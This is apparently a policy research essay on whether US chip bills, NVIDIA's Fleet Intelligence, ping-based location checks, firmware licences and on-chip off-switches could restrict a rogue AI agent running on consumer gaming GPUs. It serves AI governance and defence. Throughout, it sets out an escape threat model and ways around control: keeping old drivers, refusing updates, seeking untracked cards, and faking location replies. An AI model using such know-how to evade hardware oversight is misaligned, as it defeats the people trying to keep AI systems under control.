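The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier than the small ones. Raschka measured each open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177. These lags grow daily until a better open model comes out, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. Earlier open models that Raschka highlights were between 71 and 130 days behind at release, so three months is fairly normal for a leading one.

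Other measurements give longer lags. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if its score was statistically close to a closed model's. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the average lag to six months. Epoch AI later found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* examined 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for. The private figure is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, which is mostly what a rogue agent would face.

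After Kimi K3 came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, put the gap at three to five months. But according to a summary by 4o4-ai, he thinks closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores. All these estimates leave out models the leading companies have built but not released.

Even so, open-weight models can already do dangerous things. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. An agent with the cards to run such a model could be a threat without stealing anything from a leading lab.

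Openly published weights weaken one argument for not worrying about consumer cards. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discuss the flexHEG, a proposed security processor that would prove or restrict what an AI chip does. They expect that malicious actors could still run and fine-tune models on consumer cards, but think these actors would probably lack the weights of powerful models if flexHEGs protected legitimate AI development. Chip security can prevent the theft of weights, but it can't stop a company from publishing them, and Moonshot has published a model about three months behind the best.

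An agent that escaped from a leading lab might want to keep running its own weights. AI companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, but Epoch AI's data put GPT-4, from 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would take at least 38 cards with 24 GB each. Current models could be larger or smaller. The agent could compress its weights further or keep some of them in the computer's ordinary memory, but Epoch notes that these methods usually reduce quality or speed a lot.

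A rogue agent could also hand its work to a smaller open-weight model that fits on the cards it can afford. That model would have been trained differently and might not share the agent's goals, so the agent could have as much trouble trusting it as people have trusting AI. If so, the number of cards that matters is the number that can hold the agent's own weights, even if a small model could do the job.

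### Training across home computers

Slow links are a much bigger problem for training. A typical home connection uploads about 60 million bits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what that would mean for a model with 671 billion parameters if the computers exchanged all their adjustments to the weights at every step:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per update

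The model needs about 235,000 updates, so training would take 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways around much of this. Computers can take many training steps on their own before they compare results. One such method, DiLoCo, allows up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality. Computers can also send just the most important adjustments, rounded to a few bits. Another method is to have each computer hold only one part of the model, so that even a card with little memory can be used. These methods make training less efficient, and increasingly so as the number of participants grows. Epoch estimates that 10,000 participants might need six times as much computation as a data center to get the same result.

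*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that spread a training run over several data centers and volunteers who pool their computers over the internet. Aarne and Petrie make a confident prediction only about the volunteers, writing that training very powerful models across a large number of home computers "is unlikely to ever be feasible". By "very powerful" they mean relative to the best models of the time.

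The closest test so far is the Agora project. In 2026, Avraham and colleagues reported training an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer cards on ordinary internet connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. The system still reached 63% of the efficiency of a data center with H100 chips, and the model learned almost as well as one trained in the usual way. The project wasn't fully decentralized, because the company behind it ran the service that decided which machines could join.

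*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B. But the organizers expected each participant to have at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-center chips, so the run provides little evidence about what gaming cards can do.

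Both are tiny beside a leading model. A common estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

which gives about 2.6 × 10²² for Agora and 4.8 × 10²³ for Covenant. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶. That is about 1,000 times Covenant's total and 19,000 times Agora's. At Agora's pace, matching Grok 4 in 120 days would take around 2 million contributors, even without any further loss of efficiency. If each had one large card, they would need between a fifth and two-fifths of all the consumer cards with 24 GB or more, just to reproduce a model that is already over a year old. A rogue agent that wanted to buy that many RTX 5090s would need about $10 billion.

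The strongest reason to doubt Aarne and Petrie is how fast decentralized training is growing. Epoch AI found that the computation in decentralized runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in five and a half years, after the end of this decade. Epoch thinks the networks are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies before then, and estimates that the current growth could last three to six years. It compares the networks to Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At its peak, the project had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4.

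So the evidence supports their claim for this decade, though "ever" is harder to defend. The claim is also narrower than it may sound, because home computers could one day train a model as capable as today's best and still be far behind the frontier of that time, especially as training methods become more efficient. If a fixed level of capability is dangerous, being behind the frontier does little to reduce the danger.

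Improving an existing model is much more practical than training one from scratch. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that worked. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which separate computers can do without constant communication. According to Epoch, a 2025 project called INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines in this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, with four times as much computing power used for generating attempts as for updating the weights. A rogue agent with a few dozen cards couldn't train a rival to the leading models, but it could plausibly make a small open-weight model better at the work that earns the agent money.

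## Checking which chips a proposed control covers

None of the chip controls that the US Congress was considering in mid-2026 would have applied to a gaming card. This can be easy to miss in news reports, which usually refer to "AI chips" or just "chips", because an RTX 5090 is a capable AI chip. A rule's reach depends on which products it covers, in which places, from what date, and what it lets the government do to a covered chip. A rule that falls short on any of these can't stop an agent running on a card somebody already owns.

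### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act comes closest to the location checks that researchers have proposed. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in June for the annual defense bill, would have the Commerce Secretary require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism would have to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary names.

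The list of products starts from 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips in the Commerce Department's catalogue of restricted exports, and from related entries for computers that contain such chips. Huizenga then excludes everything "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". The Secretary must also keep adjusting the definition so that it covers only data-center products. A later Secretary therefore couldn't add gaming cards unless Congress changed the law.

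This test depends on how the maker sells a chip, not how the buyer uses it. The law would cover a single exported data-center chip in somebody's garage but not a warehouse with 1,000 RTX 5090s running an AI business. Workstation cards are harder to classify. NVIDIA sells the RTX PRO 6000 in desktop and server versions, so the law could treat two cards built around the same GPU differently.

The duty applies when someone exports a chip, ships it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. Under export law, a change of user counts as a transfer, so reselling a covered chip in Germany would trigger the duty. The duty would not apply to a chip that stays in place with the same owner and use.

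The dates are generous to the industry. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until about these dates:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report recommending mechanisms | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirements | December 2027 |
| First review of possible improvements | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if that review supports them | December 2030 |

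The first requirements can use only techniques that were already feasible when the bill became law. They must also be consistent with the recommendations in the department's report, so the rule will require little if the department recommends few measures.

The government's new powers are mostly for gathering information. The Secretary could verify who owns an exported chip and where it is, keep a record of every such chip and its current user, and require designers, sellers and shippers to supply the information. The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. Huizenga's definition includes location checks that time a signal to a trusted server. It also includes regular on-site audits and statements from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for, so the Secretary could accept a stocktake instead of any technical control.

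### What the exceptions mean for consumer cards

Huizenga added a list of "rules of construction", which tell courts and officials how not to read the law. Under each rule, nothing in the section directs the Secretary to take a particular action. This removes a duty without banning the action, and another item on the list preserves any powers the Secretary has under other laws.

Under one rule, the Secretary need not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofence would make the chip stop working outside an approved area. Even the newest data-center chips could therefore comply without an off-switch. If Congress extended the act to gaming cards, officials might learn where a card was but would still have no way to disable it.

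Under another rule, the Secretary would not have to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This looks more promising for old cards, since a check that needs only software or firmware might be possible on a card that has already left the factory. But the act does not require anyone to install one on a consumer card, and a rogue agent would be unlikely to do so voluntarily.

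These rules also exclude products "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use", although the definition of a covered product already leaves them out. The repetition makes it very unlikely that a court would mistakenly apply the law to gaming cards.

The last relevant rule exempts chips in the United States from the section's requirements. It would exempt an agent's rack of data-center chips in Ohio as well as a gaming card there.

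If Congress struck out the data-center wording, the act still wouldn't cover a used RTX 4090 in Ohio, because the card is in the United States. If Congress removed the country limit too, no duty would arise, because nobody would have exported or transferred the card. A new duty covering every card in use would probably require reporting the card's location, which doesn't stop it from running a model.

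### From amendment to defense bill

Congress has passed the annual defense bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to it has good prospects. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures. The House approved its version of the bill on July 22 (*LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, Ripon Advance, 2026). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled his support for the chip measures on December 3 (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026, quoting Politico). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH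 Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment.

The final text was not yet out on December 4, but Bloomberg expected it as soon as that week. According to Faisal's summary, the Chip Security Act, like Huizenga's amendment, applies to advanced AI chips shipped abroad and allows inventory monitoring as an alternative to location tracking. The summary doesn't cover kill switches, hardware changes or gaming cards, so the June wording on those points could still change.

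Lawmakers have been changing the bill's wording. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the House Foreign Affairs Committee's March version, which required diversion checks "to the maximum extent practicable". By June, the bill required them only to the extent the Commerce Department recommended. Rehman adds that a 2025 version had shorter deadlines. These changes made the bill milder, so a last-minute extension to tens of millions of gaming cards would be surprising.

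### Gaming cards that are fast enough to count

Slow hardware isn't the reason for the exclusion. The AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced chips to China and several other countries, shows this most clearly because it has its own speed thresholds. In the version offered by Mast (2026), in another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a chip counts as covered if it meets any of several tests. The main one uses a measure called total processing performance:

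total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The control would cover a chip that has a score of at least 4,800, a score of at least 1,600 with at least 3.2 points per square millimetre, or a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB per second. According to NVIDIA's published speeds, the RTX 5090 performs about 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations per second. Multiplying by the 4 bits gives a score of about 6,700, which is above the first threshold. Its memory bandwidth of about 1,800 GB per second is also above the bandwidth threshold.

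The same calculation works for the older cards with 24 GB of memory. The last column of the table uses the Commerce Department's 3A090 rules as revised in October 2023.

| Gaming card | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth | Meets Mast's speed tests | Covered by 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | About 2,270 | 936 GB/s | Yes, at 3.6 points per mm² | No |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | About 5,280 | 1,008 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
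| RTX 5090 (2025) | About 6,700 | 1,792 GB/s | Yes | Yes |

All three cards are fast enough, even the one from 2020. Mast leaves them out only because NVIDIA doesn't design or market them for data centers. The exclusion means the control doesn't cover most of the cards that would suit a rogue agent best.

The 3A090 rules instead exempted chips made for other uses only if their total processing performance was below 4,800. The RTX 4090 was above that, so sending one to China required a licence or advance notice to the Commerce Department. NVIDIA responded with a slightly slower model for Chinese buyers, the RTX 4090 D, which scored just under the limit. Both June amendments start from 3A090 but exclude all gaming cards, including the fastest. This keeps the cards out of the new tracking and licensing schemes, but the older export rules still apply.

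The word "licence" can also mislead. An export licence permits a company to send goods to a certain buyer. It has no effect on a card after delivery, and an RTX 4090 covered by 3A090 works exactly like one that isn't. Neither amendment creates an operating licence, which could stop a chip from running.

Mast's restrictions are still severe for the chips they cover. They would cancel existing licences for sales to the listed countries, give Congress 30 days to block new ones, and prohibit sales of the most powerful chips. Faisal reports that the December deal would ban sales of chips in the class of NVIDIA's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Mast's June licensing provisions have no such term, another sign that the negotiators rewrote parts of the package. But all these measures govern sales across borders, so they would not affect an agent whose cards are already in an allied country.

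### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress negotiated, NVIDIA announced its own tracking requirement on November 30, 2026. It would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

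The customer installs a small program on each server. According to NVIDIA, the program sends regular readings to the company's cloud service, which keeps an inventory, raises alerts and checks for tampering using attestation, a cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and software. NVIDIA's 2025 announcement lists readings that include power use, memory bandwidth, hot spots, errors and software settings. Data-center managers want this kind of information anyway, which helps explain why the service began as an optional maintenance tool. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) adds that the service estimates location partly from how long messages take to arrive.

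NVIDIA's location-tracking software only observes GPUs, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains. If a GPU turned up in China, the company might be able to work out how it got there but couldn't switch it off. This limit reflects a long-standing company position. In August 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* quoted NVIDIA's view that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them.

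The requirement leaves out many owners even of data-center chips, including American cloud companies and foreign firms that buy chips for their own use. NVIDIA's *User Interface Guide* describes a display of machines with the program installed, so a server without it doesn't appear. A missing server can be a clue if NVIDIA knows that the customer bought it, but there is no customer record to check for a card sold in a shop.

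NVIDIA says the software covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is less than 1% of the about 11.5 million such GPUs shipped in the last four quarters alone. The new requirement should raise coverage considerably.

Fleet Intelligence covers some chips that have already been sold, whereas the Chip Security Act mostly does not. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list support for older data-center chips that the service had previously rejected, including the A100 and the L40S. The L40S belongs to the same generation as the RTX 4090. NVIDIA was evidently willing to extend its tracking to chips already in use, but it did so for products it sells to data centers.

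### Why gaming cards are out, and whether smuggling rules need them

Neither Huizenga nor Mast gives a reason in the text for excluding gaming cards, but practicality is probably a large part of it. The Chip Security Act lets the government record the location and current user of each covered chip. That is manageable for data-center chips, which companies buy in bulk and keep in a limited number of buildings. Retailers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, and many are later resold. A record of their owners would mostly list people who play video games, and it would go out of date almost immediately.

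The industry also had reason to resist. Huizenga's version requires officials to study costs and lets them waive the rules if those rules damage American competitiveness. Faisal quotes Senator Jim Banks as saying that NVIDIA spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose an earlier bill of his. It is reasonable to suspect that lobbying also shaped the exclusion, though none of this shows that it did.

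Leaving gaming cards out of a control meant to stop smuggling makes sense. A Chinese company would need 600,000 RTX 5090s to match one large Rubin data center. Those cards would cost $3 billion at current US prices and draw 345 megawatts, so other chips are much more attractive to smugglers. Excluding gaming cards does have a downside, because some companies have connected large numbers of them for AI work, but export rules still restrict the fastest ones.

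Smuggling is real. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three measures, has said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Huizenga's amendment is narrower, even for data-center chips, because it allows an audit instead of a tag.

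This choice of methods is a more serious weakness than the missing gaming cards. Rehman, who says she has no legal training, points out that the audits need only be "periodic", and that an owner who knows the date can move evidence before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by arriving at short notice. The smuggler who fooled inspectors in Malaysia could have passed a scheduled audit in the same way. Regular automated location checks would work better, if someone investigated when a chip stopped responding.

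A location check also misses Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries over the internet, since those chips never move. The Commerce Department addressed this gap with a rule, reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department thinks chips are likely to be diverted, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Combined with real location checks, that could make large-scale smuggling much harder. The rule concerns data centers in third countries and, like the bills, does not cover gaming cards in private homes.

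## Testing whether controls can be added to existing cards

An update could add a location check or an operating licence to some chips that people already own. Recent data-center chips are the best candidates. Controls are harder to add to gaming cards, because even the newest ones lack the proof of identity that most of these designs need. The bigger problem is that an update works only if the owner installs it, and a rogue agent has no reason to.

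### What each control needs from the chip

| | Location check | Firmware licence | Off-switch built into the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key of its own | Yes, to prove which chip replied | Not necessarily, but each chip needs a fixed ID | No, in the main design |
| Firmware that accepts only signed code | Yes, to protect the key and the reply | Yes, and it must also refuse older versions | No |
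| Attestation | Usually | Useful for proving that the update is in place | No |
| Network connection | At every check | No, the owner can deliver licences by hand | No, the owner can deliver licences by hand |
| Resistance to tampering | Enough to protect the key | Enough to protect the firmware and the record of used licences | Thousands of separate checks |

A secret key lets a chip sign messages that no other chip could sign. Signed firmware matters because an owner who could load altered firmware could remove the control. Attestation combines the two by having the chip sign a report on its firmware. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system for protecting data on shared GPUs, describes how this works. NVIDIA permanently stores a secret in each chip and issues a matching certificate. The chip combines the secret with measurements of its firmware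 to make a signing key, then signs a report containing 64 records of its firmware and settings. A verifier compares these records with the expected values, which should reveal altered firmware.

### Timing a chip's reply

In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures the delay. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is new each time. The delay then sets a limit on distance:

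maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed

Light travels 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fiber. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through fiber.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives an example using real network delays. A signal from a chip in Tokyo would take 4.665 milliseconds to reach a server in Osaka, one way, so the chip could be at most 933 km from the server. That practically rules out China. A signal from Shanghai would take 24.24 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km. This would give an inspector a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove that the chip is in China, because all of Japan is also within that distance.

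A fast reply is much better evidence of a chip's location than a slow one, because an owner can add delay and internet traffic often takes long detours. According to IAPS, signals between Seoul and Shanghai take about as long as signals between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is nine times as far away. The remedy is to put servers close to where chips should be.

Satellite positioning would be more precise than timing, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals can be faked and often can't get through data-center walls. IAPS thinks well-equipped owners could sometimes mislead the servers used for timing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies theft of the chip's private key as the main security problem, because whoever has the key can answer from somewhere else.

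IAPS estimates that a software scheme would need several dozen servers at most and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It roughly estimates that each server would cost up to $3,000 to install and up to $6,500 a year to run, so 40 servers would cost up to about $900,000 over three years. Investigating suspicious replies would cost extra.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was more cautious. It concluded that the government could run location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. In its view, the method also had serious shortcomings that had received too little attention. It recommended a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. The checks are accurate to about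 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relied on another outlet's account of CSET's findings. That is usually enough to identify a country, but not a building.

Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, explained the comparison with inspections in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* in October. His team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them. The result strongly supports using the method on data-center chips, but it provides little evidence about gaming cards, which nobody has registered to an intended location.

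The check is also of limited use against an unwilling owner because its purpose, as IAPS describes it, is to let owners make claims about their chips that others can verify, not to monitor chips without the owner's help. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, adds that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and that it detects violations but does not enforce anything.

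### Recognizing a chip without a key

A chip with no accessible key might still be recognizable, because manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes measuring these differences before sale and having the chip repeat the measurement later. The server would compare the result with its records and time the reply as usual. Nobody recorded fingerprints for cards already sold, but an owner could still register a card's fingerprint.

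*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested five rented GPUs, including an RTX 5090 and a workstation RTX PRO 6000. An ordinary program measured how long each part of a chip took to reach different areas of memory. The RTX 5090's pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, and the measurements always distinguished it from the workstation card. These are different models, though, and the paper relies on earlier research for the harder task of telling two RTX 5090s apart.

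Alpay and Alpay's location results depended heavily on the number of reference points. With 168 of them, they placed a data-center chip within 44 km of its claimed site and rejected all 11 false locations they tried. Another test, with 30 reference points, could only narrow a machine's location to a continent and couldn't rule out Reykjavik for a machine supposedly in Sofia. They also placed a V100, a data-center chip from 2017, within 270 km of its declared site.

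This is good evidence against the claim that nobody can retrofit old cards. A basic location check can work on a chip without special hardware, at least if the owner cooperates. Alpay and Alpay point out that whoever controls the machine can refuse to run the program or cut the power. A fingerprint also can't turn a card off.

### An operating licence in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a licence that an update could add to some existing AI chips. It would work as follows:

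1. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
2. It looks for a licence that carries the regulator's signature, names this particular chip and is still unused.
3. If it finds one, it marks the licence as used and adds the permitted number of clock cycles to its allowance.
4. It subtracts cycles as it works. At zero, it stops until it receives another licence.

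The example licence in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last almost six days at 2 GHz. The chip doesn't need to be online, since the owner could request licences by email and load them by hand.

The chip needs firmware verification, protection against reinstalling older firmware, and memory that an attacker can't easily change. NVIDIA's documentation suggests that the H100 has all three. Petrie, who didn't have access to the chip's internal design, estimated that a simple version might take three months to develop and a sturdier one six, with deployment possible within a year.

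Physical attacks could defeat the licence, but Petrie expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles offer more protection against a company with thousands of smuggled chips than against an opponent who needs only one working card and can ruin several to get it.

The design would also work poorly in homes. In its simplest form, the chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so a gaming PC that its owner shuts down every night would need a new licence every day. Petrie suggests recording used licences in a small permanent memory, which may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. At one bit per licence, 100 bits would last that PC a little over three months. Alternatively, the chip could request permission each time it starts, which would usually require an internet connection.

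If 190 million cards had to renew every week and even 0.1% of renewals failed, 190,000 cards would stop working each week. Most households, unlike data-center companies, can't employ someone to deal with that.

### Hardware added to old chips or built into new ones

Developers could also attach a separate processor that monitors or restricts the chip, and seal both inside a protective enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests plugging the processor into a spare slot or installing it in place of a server's network controller or management module. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2024 that developers could probably design and test one version of this setup in less than two years, then retrofit it to existing chips.

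The enclosure stops the owner from removing the extra processor. One kind makes tampering visible to an inspector, and another permanently disables the chip when it detects tampering. Makers of security hardware already protect small processors this way. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the four devices with the highest security rating, although researchers broke an older one. Petrie and Aarne don't know how well these devices would withstand an attack by a government. AI chips are larger than the processors now protected this way and produce much more heat, so the enclosure would need a new design.

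These controls suit gaming PCs poorly. A gaming PC normally has no management module to replace, and a model can run on one card without sending its working data through the network controller. Someone would also have to visit every machine. At an hour per card, adding controls to the 5 to 10 million cards that have at least 24 GB of memory would take 2,500 to 5,000 person-years. A government could hire that many people, but finding the cards and getting permission to open the computers would be much harder. If the enclosure only shows tampering, someone would also have to return to inspect it.

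*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security circuits through each future chip. Each circuit controls an essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and starts with a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number, waits for a licence signed for that number, and stops its part of the chip when the allowance runs out. At fewer than 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

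The switch works by withholding permission because a shutdown command might never reach a chip that is offline, shielded from radio signals, or in an unknown location. The circuits are repeated so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the calculations around them. Petrie considers this significantly more secure than the firmware design, where an attacker could concentrate on a single weak point. The stated goal is to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more, so the design isn't guaranteed to stop someone who unlocks a few.

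No update can add these circuits to an existing card. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the circuits share no protective boundary and that no working prototypes of such on-chip controls exist. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use.

### What gaming cards already have

NVIDIA's gaming cards have some of the necessary features. The table covers the five main generations since 2016. NVIDIA launched each generation's workstation cards at around the same time as its gaming cards.

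| Generation | Gaming cards | Signed firmware | GPU System Processor | Attestation offered to owners | End of regular driver updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | GTX 10 series, 2016 | Yes | No | No | October 2025 |
| Turing | RTX 20 series, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | About 2027 |
| Ampere | RTX 30 series, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | About 2029 |
| Ada Lovelace | RTX 40 series, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | About 2031 |
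| Blackwell | RTX 50 series, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | About 2034 |

Only the Pascal date is settled. The others assume that NVIDIA supports each generation for nine years, roughly as long as it supported Pascal.

The GPU System Processor is a small processor that manages the rest of the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider such processors especially promising for controls because they have direct access to what the chip is doing and are hard to tamper with. NVIDIA could probably write firmware for an RTX 3090 or 4090 that checks for a licence. It is less clear whether NVIDIA could make the licence secure, because it publishes little about protected memory on gaming cards.

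Attestation is the clearest gap. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* says that attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, so even the H100's generation has to run the software without it. The software also needs a data-center driver, and an administrator has to install it. Alpay and Alpay found that attestation isn't available to someone renting a consumer Blackwell card.

But the lack of a service doesn't prove that a card lacks the hardware for it. The RTX 5090 shares its chip design with the server version of the RTX PRO 6000, so the newest gaming cards may contain security features that NVIDIA has never switched on. The RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, which make up much of the stock of 24 GB cards, are less likely to have such dormant features.

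AMD's cards are a smaller part of the stock. IAPS thinks they probably contain a security processor too, but AMD would need to develop its own update.

### Getting an update onto the cards

Gaming cards can take new firmware after sale. In 2021, NVIDIA and its partners gave owners of RTX 30 cards an update that added Resizable BAR, a feature that speeds up some games. Owners had a reason to install that update, but one that could disable the card would offer them nothing, and NVIDIA would have to agree to sign it. NVIDIA opposes kill switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favor of location checks, also opposes them, so adding kill switches to gaming cards has few obvious political supporters.

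Petrie suggests that owners of AI chips could be made to update by law, as a condition on future purchases, or as a condition of the warranty. These could work well on a cloud company that buys new chips every year. But an agent with a used RTX 3090 has no warranty to lose and might never buy from NVIDIA directly.

Automatic updates would reach many more people. Windows can install graphics drivers without prompting the user, and from Turing onward the driver can load firmware for the GPU System Processor. But if a card's licence check depends on the driver, the owner can avoid the check by keeping an old driver. Protection against older versions helps only after the owner installs the new firmware, which raises the minimum version stored in the card.

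Adding controls through updates also gets harder as cards age. NVIDIA ended regular drivers for Pascal in October 2025 and planned to provide security updates until October 2028. After that, the company would have to restart work on a discontinued product to add a control. The cards keep working without updates, but new AI programs will increasingly fail on them because NVIDIA dropped Pascal from version 13 of CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its GPUs. An agent could avoid this by keeping the older software it already has.

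The end of Pascal support matters fairly little, since that generation's gaming cards have at most 12 GB of memory. The cards with 24 GB or more are mostly from Ampere and later, and NVIDIA will probably be able to update those for years. The main obstacles to adding controls to them are that they lack attestation and that owners can choose not to install an update.

Cooperative owners could make things harder for an agent in one way, by installing an update that permanently prevents a card from returning to older firmware. The control would then stay on the card when its owner sold it. If 80% of the large cards received such an update, 1 to 2 million would remain without it. If agents could get 1% of these and needed four cards per copy, they could run at most 2,500 to 5,000 copies, down from 12,500 to 25,000 without the update.

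That would be a real reduction, but probably smaller than calculated, because agents could look specifically for cards that had missed the update, and sellers would soon learn that some buyers paid more for them. The remaining cards would still be enough for thousands of copies. A mass update could therefore help limit the number of copies, but it couldn't meet the strict standard.

### Why a silent card proves little

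IAPS suggests treating chips that stop reporting their location as suspicious. This makes sense in a data center, where chips normally stay connected, but a household card may fail to report for many innocent reasons. It may be in a drawer, broken, offline, or running old software, or its owner may dislike tracking.

Suppose that all existing cards could somehow answer location checks, and that 190 million of them have lawful owners. If 20% of those never reply, there are 38 million silent lawful cards. Now add 10,000 cards belonging to rogue agents, all of them silent:

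10,000 ÷ (38,000,000 + 10,000) ≈ 0.03%

Only about one silent card in 3,800 would belong to an agent. A silent card would be five times as likely to be rogue as a card chosen at random, but rogue cards are so rare that an inspector would almost always find a lawful owner's old gaming PC. For half of the silent cards to be rogue, only 10,000 lawful cards could be silent, so 99.995% of lawful owners would have to reply.

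Investigators could narrow the search considerably by looking only at cards with at least 24 GB of memory. If 20% of those 5 to 10 million cards were silent, the 10,000 rogue cards would make up 0.5% to 1% of the silent group. Investigators could perhaps narrow the search further using electricity records or purchases of several cards at once. They would still need to know who owned each card, and no register of owners exists.

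The calculation also assumes that rogue agents stay silent, but an agent with a card in a permitted country could install the software and reply truthfully.

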